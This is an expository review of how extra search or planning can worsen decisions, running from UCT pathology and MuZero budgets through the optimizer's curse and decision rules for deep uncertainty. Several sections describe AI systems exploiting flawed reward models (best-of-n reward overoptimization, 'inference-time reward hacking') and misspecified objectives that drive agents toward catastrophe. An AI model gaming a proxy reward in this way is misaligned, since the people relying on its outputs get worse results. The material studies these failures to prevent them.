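Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that, with a critical rate of 1 and perfect labels, UCT shows lookahead pathology whenever c is at least √(N³/(2 ln N)), where N is the number of positions it searches. This requires an extreme c, about 330 for 100 positions and about 233,000 for 10,000. The average results lie between 0 and 1, so with such a large c they don't affect the search, and UCT explores the tree level by level.

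The experiments are better evidence about practical use because pathology often appeared at much lower values of c. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings, most of them with trees 50 moves deep, and let UCT search between 10 and 100,000 positions. To imitate realistic value estimates, they drew values at random from the chess program Stockfish's evaluations of won and lost positions.

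With a critical rate of 1, extra search made decisions worse at every setting tested. With a rate of 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and c was high. With a rate of 0.5, it almost never happened. Minimax also showed this pathology in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more. This differs from the 2010 findings because the value estimates were not coarse. In Pearl's game, by contrast, UCT showed little or no pathology.

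Many chess positions have critical rates as high as those of the artificial positions. In samples of about 20,000 chess positions, Nguyen and Ramanujan found that 40–50% had a critical rate above 0.9. These high rates do not by themselves show that longer searches make chess programs worse. In the artificial games, each position's value estimate is drawn separately, so the estimates of neighbouring positions share no information beyond who is winning. In chess, a blunder often loses a piece, and the value estimates of all the positions that follow can reflect that loss. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT shows pathology in real applications. They advise users to plot a program's decision quality against its search budget before relying on the program.

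### Search budgets in agents that learn

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) varied the search budget of MuZero, then among the strongest agents. MuZero learns a world model, a value estimate and a *policy prior* that suggests promising actions, and it combines all three in a Monte Carlo tree search. The eight tasks included Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots.

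On a scale where an untrained agent scored 0 and the full version of MuZero scored 100, an agent that only ever looked one step ahead had a median score of 47. An agent that searched fully during training but not afterwards scored 90. Most of the benefit of search therefore came from helping the agent learn, although search after training remained important in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright.

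Agents trained with searches only two steps deep did nearly as well in most tasks as those trained with deeper searches, and reasonably well even in Go and Sokoban. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but hurt performance in Minipacman, a simplified version of the same game. Running more simulations per move during training helped overall, but too many made the agent worse in several tasks.

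Extra search after training brought little benefit outside Go. In the other seven tasks, raising the budget to 625 simulations per move lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the usual budgets of 10 to 50. Errors in the learned world model could have caused this, so Hamrick and colleagues replaced the model with an exact simulator. The Ms. Pacman score more than doubled, partly because the simulator revealed hidden information about the ghosts, but the median gain across tasks was only about two points.

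More search can lower an agent's scores even with an exact simulator. When Minipacman agents faced unfamiliar mazes, their scores fell sharply beyond 125 simulations with the learned world model and began to decline at 3,125 with the exact simulator. The simulator eliminated errors in the world model, but errors remained in the value estimate and the policy prior.

Hamrick and colleagues also tried breadth-first search, which examines every action equally and ignores the policy prior. The agent's performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, comparing all five actions by their estimated values gave much worse results than following the policy prior without search. This is probably because the agent had rarely taken bad actions in training, so its value estimates for the positions they led to were poor. Breadth-first search includes those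 positions in the comparison, and choosing the highest estimate favours estimates that are too high.

*Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (Unverzagt, 2023) reports a similar weakness in a MuZero-style agent that learned tic-tac-toe by playing against itself. After training, the agent made about 340 bad decisions across all the positions that can arise in the game. In one of them, its value estimate wrongly favoured a losing move, and planning with that estimate did not correct the mistake. When Unverzagt made the agent play some random moves during training, the average number of bad decisions fell to 0.8.

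Go programs gain a lot from search, but they can have the same weakness. Unverzagt describes a strategy that beats KataGo, a professional-strength Go program, and is simple enough for an amateur to use. The strategy steers the game into positions that never came up in KataGo's training games, where KataGo's value estimates are poor.

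## What happens when a search picks the highest estimate

The overestimation that hurt the MuZero agents in breadth-first search can affect any agent that chooses between options by comparing imperfect estimates. Random error is enough to cause it, even when the value estimates are unbiased and the world model is accurate.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent compares three options that are all truly worth zero, and each estimate contains a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the agent picks the highest. The highest of three such errors averages 0.85, so the chosen option turns out, on average, 0.85 worse than the agent expected. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the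 average disappointment at about 2 for 30 options.

In this example the disappointment does no harm, because every option is worth the same. When the true values differ, the disappointment is smaller and the choice matters more. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighboring values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

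Considering more options can make an agent overestimate its choice by more and still lead it to a better option. If the options' true values and the errors in their estimates both vary around zero with a spread of 1, the highest of 10 estimates averages 2.18. True values and errors contribute equally to the variation in the estimates, so on average half of that figure is error and the chosen option is worth 1.09. With 100 options, the highest estimate averages 3.55 and the chosen option is worth 1.77 on average.

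### When more options make the choice worse

The result changes if some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose each option's error has a 5% chance of having a spread of 10 instead of 1, and the agent still picks the highest estimate.

| Options compared | Winner's estimate, equal noise | Winner's true value, equal noise | Winner's estimate, 5% very noisy | Winner's true value, 5% very noisy |
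|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 22.5 | 0.2 |

With 10 options, there is a 60% chance that none of the estimates is very noisy. With 1,000, about 50 are, and one of those is almost always the highest, because an ordinary estimate rarely exceeds 5 while a very noisy one often exceeds 10. On average, the true value of an option with a very noisy estimate is only 1/101 of that estimate, because true values have a variance of 1 and very noisy estimates have a total variance of 101. The agent does best with between 10 and 20 options, because searching beyond that mostly finds larger errors.

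A government department might face this problem when it lists possible water projects. Most are ordinary dams and pipelines with fairly reliable cost estimates, but a few rely on untested technology. A longer list contains more untested projects, and the one with the most overoptimistic estimate goes to the top.

### Shrinking each estimate by its own noise

The standard repair is to pull each estimate towards the average of the group before comparing them. If the true values have a variance of τ² and the error in estimate i has a variance of σᵢ², the corrected estimate is

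group average + [τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²)] × (estimate − group average)

In the example, the agent halves the ordinary estimates and divides the very noisy ones by 101. The option with the highest corrected estimate is worth 1.07 on average with 10 options, 1.76 with 100 and 2.28 with 1,000, almost as much as if none of the estimates had been very noisy. The corrected estimates are also right on average, which removes the disappointment. Scaling every estimate by the same factor would remove it too, but the agent would still choose the same option as before.

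This works well when the agent can measure the noise. Technology companies, for example, test many changes to a website on random samples of users and keep the changes with the best results. They can calculate the sampling error of each test. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a correction for such tests that gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so the result depends less on the analyst's assumptions about the true effects.

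An agent can correct for noise without knowing which options are very noisy, if it knows how common they are. In the example, an estimate of 4 probably belongs to an ordinary option and implies a true value of about 1.5, while an estimate of 12 almost certainly belongs to a very noisy option and implies a true value of about 0.1. The agent should therefore prefer the option with the lower estimate.

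But the agent does need to know roughly how large the errors in the very noisy estimates are. If it believes these errors have a spread of 3 when the real figure is 10, it divides the estimates by 10 instead of 101. Among 1,000 options, the best of the very noisy ones then gets a corrected estimate of about 2.25 on average, nearly level with the best ordinary option, so the agent will still often choose it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the related point that the correction leaves some bias when the agent assumes the wrong distribution of true values. The agent can try to learn that distribution from the options themselves, but the estimates alone show only their total spread, not how much of it is error.

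Under deep uncertainty, the size of the error is usually unknown, as it was for Knight's manufacturer. The options with the least reliable estimates also tend to be untried, so there is no record of past errors to learn from.

### Best-of-n sampling and reward overoptimization

Researchers can measure all this with language models, because a model can produce as many options as they want. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The scorer is usually a *reward model*, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its score is a proxy for what people want, and n directly measures planning compute.

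Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then selected answers by the proxy score and checked how the gold model scored them.

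As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is *reward overoptimization*. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of selection by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's usual answers. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n−1)/n. Writing d for its square root, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

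where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores.

The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If it peaked at n = 1,000, it would return to its starting level at an n of about 50 billion, according to the formula. Best-of-n overoptimizes slowly because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Training a model by reinforcement learning to maximize the same score can produce a much larger divergence.

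Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score always means a higher gold score on average, as in the example with equal noise. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better there, for example, the proxy may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

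Such errors can go unnoticed when n is small. If one answer in 1,000 gets a huge undeserved score, best-of-10 returns such an answer about 1% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time.

### What heavy-tailed errors change

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as true value plus an error assumed to be independent of it. In their model, what happens as the winning score becomes extremely high depends on the *tails* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

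Suppose an option scores 20. If true value and error are both normally distributed with a spread of 1, the most likely explanation is a true value of 10 and an error of 10, because one value of 20 is far less likely than two of 10. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but not vanishingly so, the most likely explanation is an ordinary option with an error of about 20. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of an option with an extreme score falls back to the average of all options, so the agent does no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the score rises.

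The mixture of ordinary and very noisy options falls between these cases. Each option's error is normally distributed, so the mixture's tail is technically light. The winner's true value falls until there are a few hundred options, then rises slowly, reaching only about 0.4 with a million. In any realistic search, the mixture would behave much like a heavy tail.

It also matters whether the errors are independent of the options' true values. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which mediocre options have noisy estimates and all other options have exact ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but mediocre options still get the highest estimates.

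Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails, so heavy tails may not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depend on the quality of the answer. But samples of 16,000 and 30,000 texts provide little evidence about errors that occur once in a million.

### How many samples are too many

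Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how much best-of-n can lose compared with a good way of answering. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the limit is

C/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term is the risk that none of the n answers is good. C is larger when the model rarely writes good answers. The second term is the loss from errors in the reward model, where ε² is its average squared error on the model's usual answers. Selecting the best of n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so an error that is rare among the usual answers can become more common. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms add up to 0.20 for 100 samples, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000.

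This is a worst-case guarantee, but Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the loss does grow with the square root of n. In their experiments, the quality of the reward model mattered a great deal. They used a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, to answer school mathematics questions from GSM8K, with 8,192 samples per question. Compared with taking a single answer, choosing by the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while choosing by the strongest raised it by 13.1%.

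Their correction sets the strength of the selection independently of the number of samples. It picks answers at random, favouring higher-scoring ones but limiting how strongly it favours any of them. Its guarantee doesn't weaken with more samples. With the weakest reward model, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the strongest, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than plain best-of-n.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the best stopping point instead. They state a theorem that, under certain conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, which makes the peak easy to find. The theorem seems to require a fairly simple relationship between score and quality, because the winner's true value changes direction twice in the example with very noisy options. Their method, HedgeTune, also needs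 some measurements of true reward to locate the peak. Developers can get these for mathematics questions with known answers, but not for a dam that hasn't been built.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) come closest to shrinking each estimate according to how noisy it is. They trained a small network on a language model's typical answers to predict how the reward model represents them internally. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, and the system subtracts a penalty from the answer's score. On GSM8K, accuracy with plain best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%.

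The reward model did worse on BigBench-Hard, a harder set of reasoning problems. Accuracy with plain best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, while with the penalty it fell only to 11.0%. Choosing the least unusual answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%. A penalty on unusual answers protects against a bad scorer, but it will also reject a good answer of an unfamiliar kind.

More training data allow more search. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of the KL divergence K, whichever is smaller. K should therefore grow in step with log M, because selecting harder than that brings no further gain and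 risks overoptimization. The best gains in their experiments fitted this square-root curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several settings. Even if every comparison is relevant, the theoretical ceiling on the gain is only about 37% higher with 300,000 comparisons than with 600.

A reliable check removes most of the danger of picking the highest estimate. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) distinguishes the chance that at least one sample is correct, which keeps rising as more samples are drawn, from the chance that the system selects a correct one. A proof checker can let the system select a correct proof whenever one has been sampled, because it rejects every faulty proof. A finite set of software tests is less reliable because it may pass a faulty program.

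More search can help even when the check on candidate answers is imperfect, as long as the check examines the right things. *FineVerify* (2026) tests a system that researches hard questions on the web and uses the evidence it finds to check each candidate answer against smaller questions. The system's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one sample to 70.0% with 16. Another method, which asked a model to combine all the candidates into one answer, stopped improving at 12 samples.

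### Objectives that leave something out

An agent can also choose badly without any estimation error, as the agent sizing a town's water system did because its objective left out what the residents cared about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove conditions under which this kind of omission must eventually do harm.

In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The agent's objective includes only some of them, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise the objective's value until it can't raise it any further.

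One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of the other two, and the agent changes the members of each pair equally:

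| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Agent's objective | What the designers value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The agent helps at first, because it corrects a shortage of revenue and engagement. Later it gives up more of the other attributes for smaller gains. The last step raises the agent's objective by 0.14 and lowers the designers' by almost 2.

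Under the first theorem, if an agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible level. This is because any resources still going to a missing attribute could instead raise an attribute the objective includes.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. The agent will eventually push the designers' utility below any level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the set of feasible states at or above any given utility is *compact*. Here compactness mainly means that utility can't be kept up while some attribute moves towards plus or minus infinity. Diminishing returns or rising costs usually ensure this, because gains in revenue then stop making up for the loss of diversity. If the site could instead trade one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue forever, and the designers valued both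 equally, the agent would do no harm however far it went.

The theorem also assumes that:

- **The objective never changes.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they update it regularly.
- **The agent optimizes completely.** The theorem describes where the process ends, so it doesn't rule out large gains along the way or show how much computation an agent needs to pass the peak.
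- **Using less of an omitted attribute always frees resources.** In the website example this stops at zero, which is why the designers end with 14.14 instead of an unlimited loss.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to objectives that may mention everything but get some of it wrong. The agent in the paper knows exactly what outcome each possible policy will produce, and maximizes a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. The paper gives conditions under which this agent's results are far worse than those of an agent acting at random, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A random policy is useless but safe, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. Under the same conditions, an agent with the right amount of capability produces valuable results.

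These conclusions depend on the assumptions that the vast majority of possible outcomes are much worse than the present and that the agent can bring about almost any of them. This may be true of a highly capable system with broad control over a power grid, but it isn't true of a program that only ranks the three designs for the Mwache dam, where even the worst choice does limited damage.

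## Decision rules for when probabilities cannot be trusted

An agent can correct its overestimates if it knows roughly how large its errors are, but under deep uncertainty it usually doesn't know. It can still list possible futures and calculate how each option would do in each of them. It can then use one of several decision rules to choose an option without assigning a probability to each future.

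### How the rules choose

Suppose a town is choosing between four water projects and considers four possible climates. These invented figures give each project's net benefit in millions of dollars:

| Project | Very dry | Dry | Wet | Very wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 160 | 60 | −10 | −30 |
| Expandable dam | 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Small dam | −40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Repairing leaks | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

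An expected-value calculation and three rules that don't use probabilities each pick a different project:

- *Expected value* weights each payoff by the probability of its climate. If the town gives every climate a probability of 25%, the large dam is best, at $45 million.
- *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst case. That is repairing leaks, which never brings in less than $20 million.
- *Minimax regret* looks at how far each option falls short of the best option for the climate that occurs. It picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. The expandable dam's largest regret is 60, compared with 80 for the large dam, 140 for repairing leaks and 200 for the small dam.
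- *Robust satisficing* picks the option that does acceptably in the widest range of futures. If the town considers $30 million acceptable, the small dam wins because it reaches that figure in three of the four climates.

The expected-value answer is sensitive to the probability of a very dry climate. If the other three climates are equally likely, the large dam is best when that probability is above about 18%, and the small dam is best when it is below 16%. A town that can't tell 10% from 25% therefore can't rely on this calculation.

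The other rules also have weaknesses. Maximin would still choose to repair leaks if the large dam were worth billions in three climates and $19 million in the fourth. The choice under robust satisficing depends on the threshold. The town would repair leaks if it considered $20 million acceptable, but build the large dam if it required $55 million.

Extra planning compute also affects the rules differently. Simulating more futures can lower the worst case found for an option but never raise it, so a planner that uses maximin may base its choice on the most extreme future it has simulated, however implausible.

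### Robust Decision Making

Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. A conventional optimizer compares many plans using one set of probabilities. Analysts using RDM typically test a few plans against hundreds or thousands of futures to find the conditions in which each plan fails.

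In 2000, Robalino and Lempert used RDM to study whether governments should subsidize energy-efficient technologies as well as taxing carbon emissions. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe how the analysis worked:

1. **Build a model.** The researchers simulated a varied population of energy users, whose decisions affected the economy and therefore one another's later decisions.
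2. **Choose plans to compare.** They compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two.
3. **Set ranges for the unknowns.** Evidence fixed some numbers, such as a pre-industrial carbon dioxide level of 280 parts per million. Others could only be given a range. For example, the elasticity of economic growth with respect to energy costs could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.
4. **Generate futures.** There were far too many combinations to test, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest.
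5. **Find what matters.** The researchers identified the five numbers that mattered most to the decision, fixed the others at their averages, and calculated each plan's regret in each future.
6. **Look for counterexamples.** The last step is to search the full range of combinations for futures that contradict the conclusions. If there are any, the analysts can revise the plans or the set of futures and start again.

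The study found that the combined policy can work better than a tax alone if energy users have different preferences and the technologies benefit greatly from larger-scale production, people learn about them by adopting them, or both. Robalino and Lempert also mapped how the choice depends on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy has these learning and scale effects. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. A government could use this result without agreeing on exact probabilities.

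RDM therefore uses a lot of computation without producing a single best plan. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that it "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider.

A later application to the Colorado River shows how specific the results can be. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states considered 23,508 futures. They found that water deliveries to the river's lower basin were at risk if the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (18.5 cubic kilometres) and the river went through an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. Managers can watch for these conditions without knowing how likely they are. The planners also tested strategies that would add measures such as water recycling only when reservoir levels or recent flows dropped below set limits.

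Searching for failures has its own risks. The worst simulated future may be the one where the model is most wrong, in which case planners would be protecting against a modelling error. Planners who keep revising a plan until it passes every test may also fit it too closely to the futures they happened to generate. The search will also miss any danger that the model leaves out.

*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that many methods for deep uncertainty are themselves heuristics, suited to institutions rather than individuals. One of its examples is the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which used ideas from these methods to plan London's flood defences for the next century. Institutions can usually do more analysis than individuals and often face higher stakes, so a company buying an orchard shouldn't necessarily take the first satisfactory one, even though that is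 a sensible way for a shopper to choose an apple.

### Is robust satisficing a good rule?

The philosopher John Broome recommends making a best guess at the probabilities and maximizing expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad explain that advocates of robustness object because the best plan under one guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, under other probabilities that the evidence allows. For example, if the town guesses that a very dry climate has a 20% probability, it will build the large dam. If the true probability is 10%, the large dam has an expected value of $22 million, compared with $38 million for the small one.

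But robust satisficing may rely on hidden probabilities, because counting the futures in which a plan is acceptable gives every future the same weight. If the town divides "very dry" into three levels of drought with the same payoffs, the large dam is acceptable in four of six futures and the small dam in three. The town would switch to the large dam without learning anything new about the climate.

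An analyst can count probability distributions instead of futures, and choose the plan whose expected result is acceptable under the largest share of those distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that this may escape the objection. When evidence is poor, there may be no single correct distribution, so a plan's share of the distributions is not the probability that it will do acceptably. They find the objection harder to answer when an analyst counts futures, because exactly one future will happen. They also note that RDM researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists.

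Mogensen and Thorstad treat each distribution as a voter to explain why a planner should count the distributions under which a plan is acceptable, instead of those under which it is best. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combination of taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot also includes a second, similar combination, the 60% may split evenly between the two, and the tax wins with 40%. Letting voters approve of several options avoids this, because most voters who approve of one combination will also approve of the other.

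This defence works only if the standard for an acceptable result doesn't depend on which options are available. RDM usually measures regret, which depends on the available options. Suppose someone offers the town a desalination plant worth $230 million in a very dry climate and −$100 million in the others. The expandable dam's largest regret rises from $60 million to $130 million, while the large dam's stays at $80 million. The minimax regret choice switches from the expandable dam to the large one, even though the town rejects the plant and neither dam's payoffs have changed.

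Lempert and colleagues favour judging policies by regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, especially where the main aim is to avoid catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. But a fixed threshold can be hard to agree on. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out that members of a group may disagree about how much is satisfactory, and even about which goods to count.

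The voting argument is inconclusive, since other voting methods that need no threshold might work better still. RDM also has no track record to consult, because it is fairly new and the long-run effects of the policies it informed mostly haven't happened yet. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, existing evaluations cover how decision-makers use and perceive RDM's tools, not how their decisions eventually turn out.

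### Simple rules against unknown opponents

In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig used simulated games to calculate how well ten decision rules do. Two players play each game only once and choose at the same time. They don't know how their opponent makes decisions, and some of the payoffs may be hidden from them.

The games had between 2 and 20 actions per player, and between 0 and 80% of the payoffs were hidden. The players' interests tended to align, to conflict, or to be unrelated. For each combination of these settings, the researchers generated 25,000 games and played every rule against every other. Players filled in hidden payoffs with estimates based on the visible ones.

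The simplest of the successful rules was *Level-1*, in which a player ignores the opponent's payoffs and assumes that the opponent is equally likely to take any action. In one example, a player's first action yields 58, 32 or 94, depending on what the opponent does, the second yields 34, 23 or 37, and the third yields 70, 41 or 23. The averages are about 61, 31 and 45, so a Level-1 player takes the first action. The most complex rule was to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of actions in which each is the best reply to the other. This requires the opponent's payoffs as well, and in this example it leads to the third action.

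The table shows average payoffs. Individual payoffs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 100. The worst opponent is the one whose rule gives the player the lowest average payoff.

| Rule | All opponents | Worst opponent | Worst opponent when interests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-1 (Level-1, but first rules out actions that are never sensible for the opponent) | 27.7 | 8.2 | −21.6 |
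| Level-1 | 27.4 | 7.9 | −23.5 |
| Highest joint payoff | 22.8 | 2.7 | −9.8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 21.2 | 2.2 | −8.7 |
| Maximin | 17.5 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Random choice | 1.3 | −5.4 | −15.3 |

Level-1 did well partly because hidden payoffs seldom changed its choice. It averages many payoffs, so one bad estimate has little effect, whereas a single wrong payoff can change which actions form an equilibrium. But Level-1 is predictable, and when interests conflicted, its worst result was lower than that of random choice, probably because some opponents choose the best reply to it.

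Maximin did best in that situation, although its cautious choices earned less on average. This result gives the town little reason to use maximin, because rainfall doesn't respond to the choice of dam the way an opponent can respond to a player's rule. Level-1's success doesn't show that agents should avoid probabilities either, because applying Level-1 to the town's table is the same as calculating expected value with a 25% probability for each climate.

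The comparison also put the Nash rule at a disadvantage. The rule used only equilibria in which each player picks one definite action, and chose at random when a game had none. Of the games with 20 actions, conflicting interests and no hidden payoffs, 93% had no such equilibrium. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig left out equilibria in which players randomize between actions, partly because finding them all can take more than eight hours for a single 20-action game. When they counted only games with an equilibrium in definite actions, the Nash rule was in the top group on average payoff, but a simpler rule always did about as well.

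### Ignoring the distant future

A person can face deep uncertainty even when deciding whether to get up early. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) considers the view that the expected value of most actions depends mainly on their effects on the distant future. Getting up early, for example, might help someone write a book that influences a political leader decades later. Nobody can say whether such effects would be good or bad overall, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*. On this view, a person seems either to have no basis for choosing or to have to model centuries of consequences before making even a small decision.

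Thorstad and Mogensen reject several solutions:

- **Assigning precise probabilities.** The decision could depend on whether getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe and sleeping in has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance. Nobody can judge such small differences.
- **Assuming that unknown effects cancel out.** People usually have some evidence about long-run effects, such as the fact that getting up early may make them more productive. It would be a remarkable coincidence if all such considerations balanced exactly.
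- **Using a set of probability distributions.** Some distributions would favour getting up and others sleeping in. Depending on the rule for combining them, almost everything is permissible, almost nothing is, the question has no answer, or only the most extreme distributions count.

Their own solution is to separate what to do from how to decide. An investor who buys the best available share because voices in his head told him to has made a good choice by a bad procedure. People may also know a sensible way to decide without knowing which action is best.

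The right procedure depends on the stakes. Someone with a billion dollars to donate should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-run effects of projects meant to shape the distant future. Someone with $500 to donate should let a larger organization decide, if possible, or else make a rougher comparison. Someone lying in bed should decide quickly, considering only the short-term consequences.

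Simple rules are justified partly because they save effort, since a slightly better decision about when to get up isn't worth hours of work. They are also justified by the tradeoff between bias and variance, which helps explain why simple rules sometimes win prediction contests. A model of the distant future needs many variables and assumptions, such as how the speed of space travel will affect the size of the population. Nobody has observed the long-term effects of getting up early, so nobody can test the model against them. Thorstad and Mogensen don't claim simpler is always better, and they expect detailed models to help well-funded donors.

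### The problem of unknown unknowns

DiGiovanni questions this defence in *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a short online post. Unknown unknowns are considerations that nobody has thought of. People who follow a simple rule such as "be honest" may find that it often works well, but they see only its effects on the people and events around them. DiGiovanni asks why that success should extend to effects on the distant future. He considers intuitions about which procedures work well on that scale extremely unreliable.

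DiGiovanni also argues that the tradeoff between bias and variance is irrelevant when the problem is a model that leaves out something important. This goes slightly too far, because even when a simple procedure and a complex one both leave something out, the simple one has a smaller average error if its variance is lower and its bias is no larger. But checking its bias would require knowing the true long-run effects, so we can't use the tradeoff to show that a simple procedure is more accurate here.

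The argument that modelling can take too much effort still holds despite the objection. If modelling the next thousand years wouldn't noticeably improve the decision, a person in bed can reasonably skip it. But this doesn't show that the resulting choice is good for the distant future. The argument also gives a billion-dollar donor little reason to skip the modelling, since the donor can easily afford it.

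Another possible reply is that a plan that does acceptably in every future people can imagine may also be more likely to avoid disaster in futures they can't. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but are unsure whether to endorse it. It seems to work when the unknown dangers resemble the known ones. For example, if a town built spare reservoir capacity for droughts, it would also help if the population grew unexpectedly, but it could make matters worse if the dam stood on an undiscovered geological fault.

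Defenders could also argue that evolution and long experience have tested some simple rules through many changes that nobody foresaw. That history provides some evidence about human instincts such as cooperation, but only about their effects on the people who had those instincts or on their descendants. The argument gives little support to methods such as RDM because institutions learn their decision procedures rather than evolving them, as *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out.

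DiGiovanni's objection applies to elaborate models too, since nobody has checked their predictions about the distant future either. A donor who accepts the objection can't use long-run records to justify choosing a simple procedure or a detailed model, but can still compare the resources each requires and how well each predicts the next few years.

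## Longer reasoning and the accuracy of language models

Researchers can give a language model the same question many times and change how long it reasons to see which works better, which nobody can do with a donor's decision. *Reasoning length* is the number of tokens or steps the model writes before it answers or acts. It is only a rough measure of planning compute, since the model may use some of those tokens to recall facts or do arithmetic.

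### How researchers vary reasoning length

There are four common methods:

- **Instructions.** The researcher asks for a direct answer, or for reasoning in about seven steps.
- **Budgets.** The researcher sets a maximum number of reasoning tokens. In a stricter version called *budget forcing*, a program adds the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop early, and makes it answer once the budget runs out.
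- **Effort settings.** Many commercial models have settings such as low, medium and high. Companies do not publish exactly what these change.
- **Natural variation.** The researcher lets the model decide how much to write, then compares its long answers with its short ones.

All four concern the length of a single line of reasoning. Best-of-n sampling instead uses extra computation to draw many answers and pick one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that studies become hard to compare when researchers treat both as one "budget".

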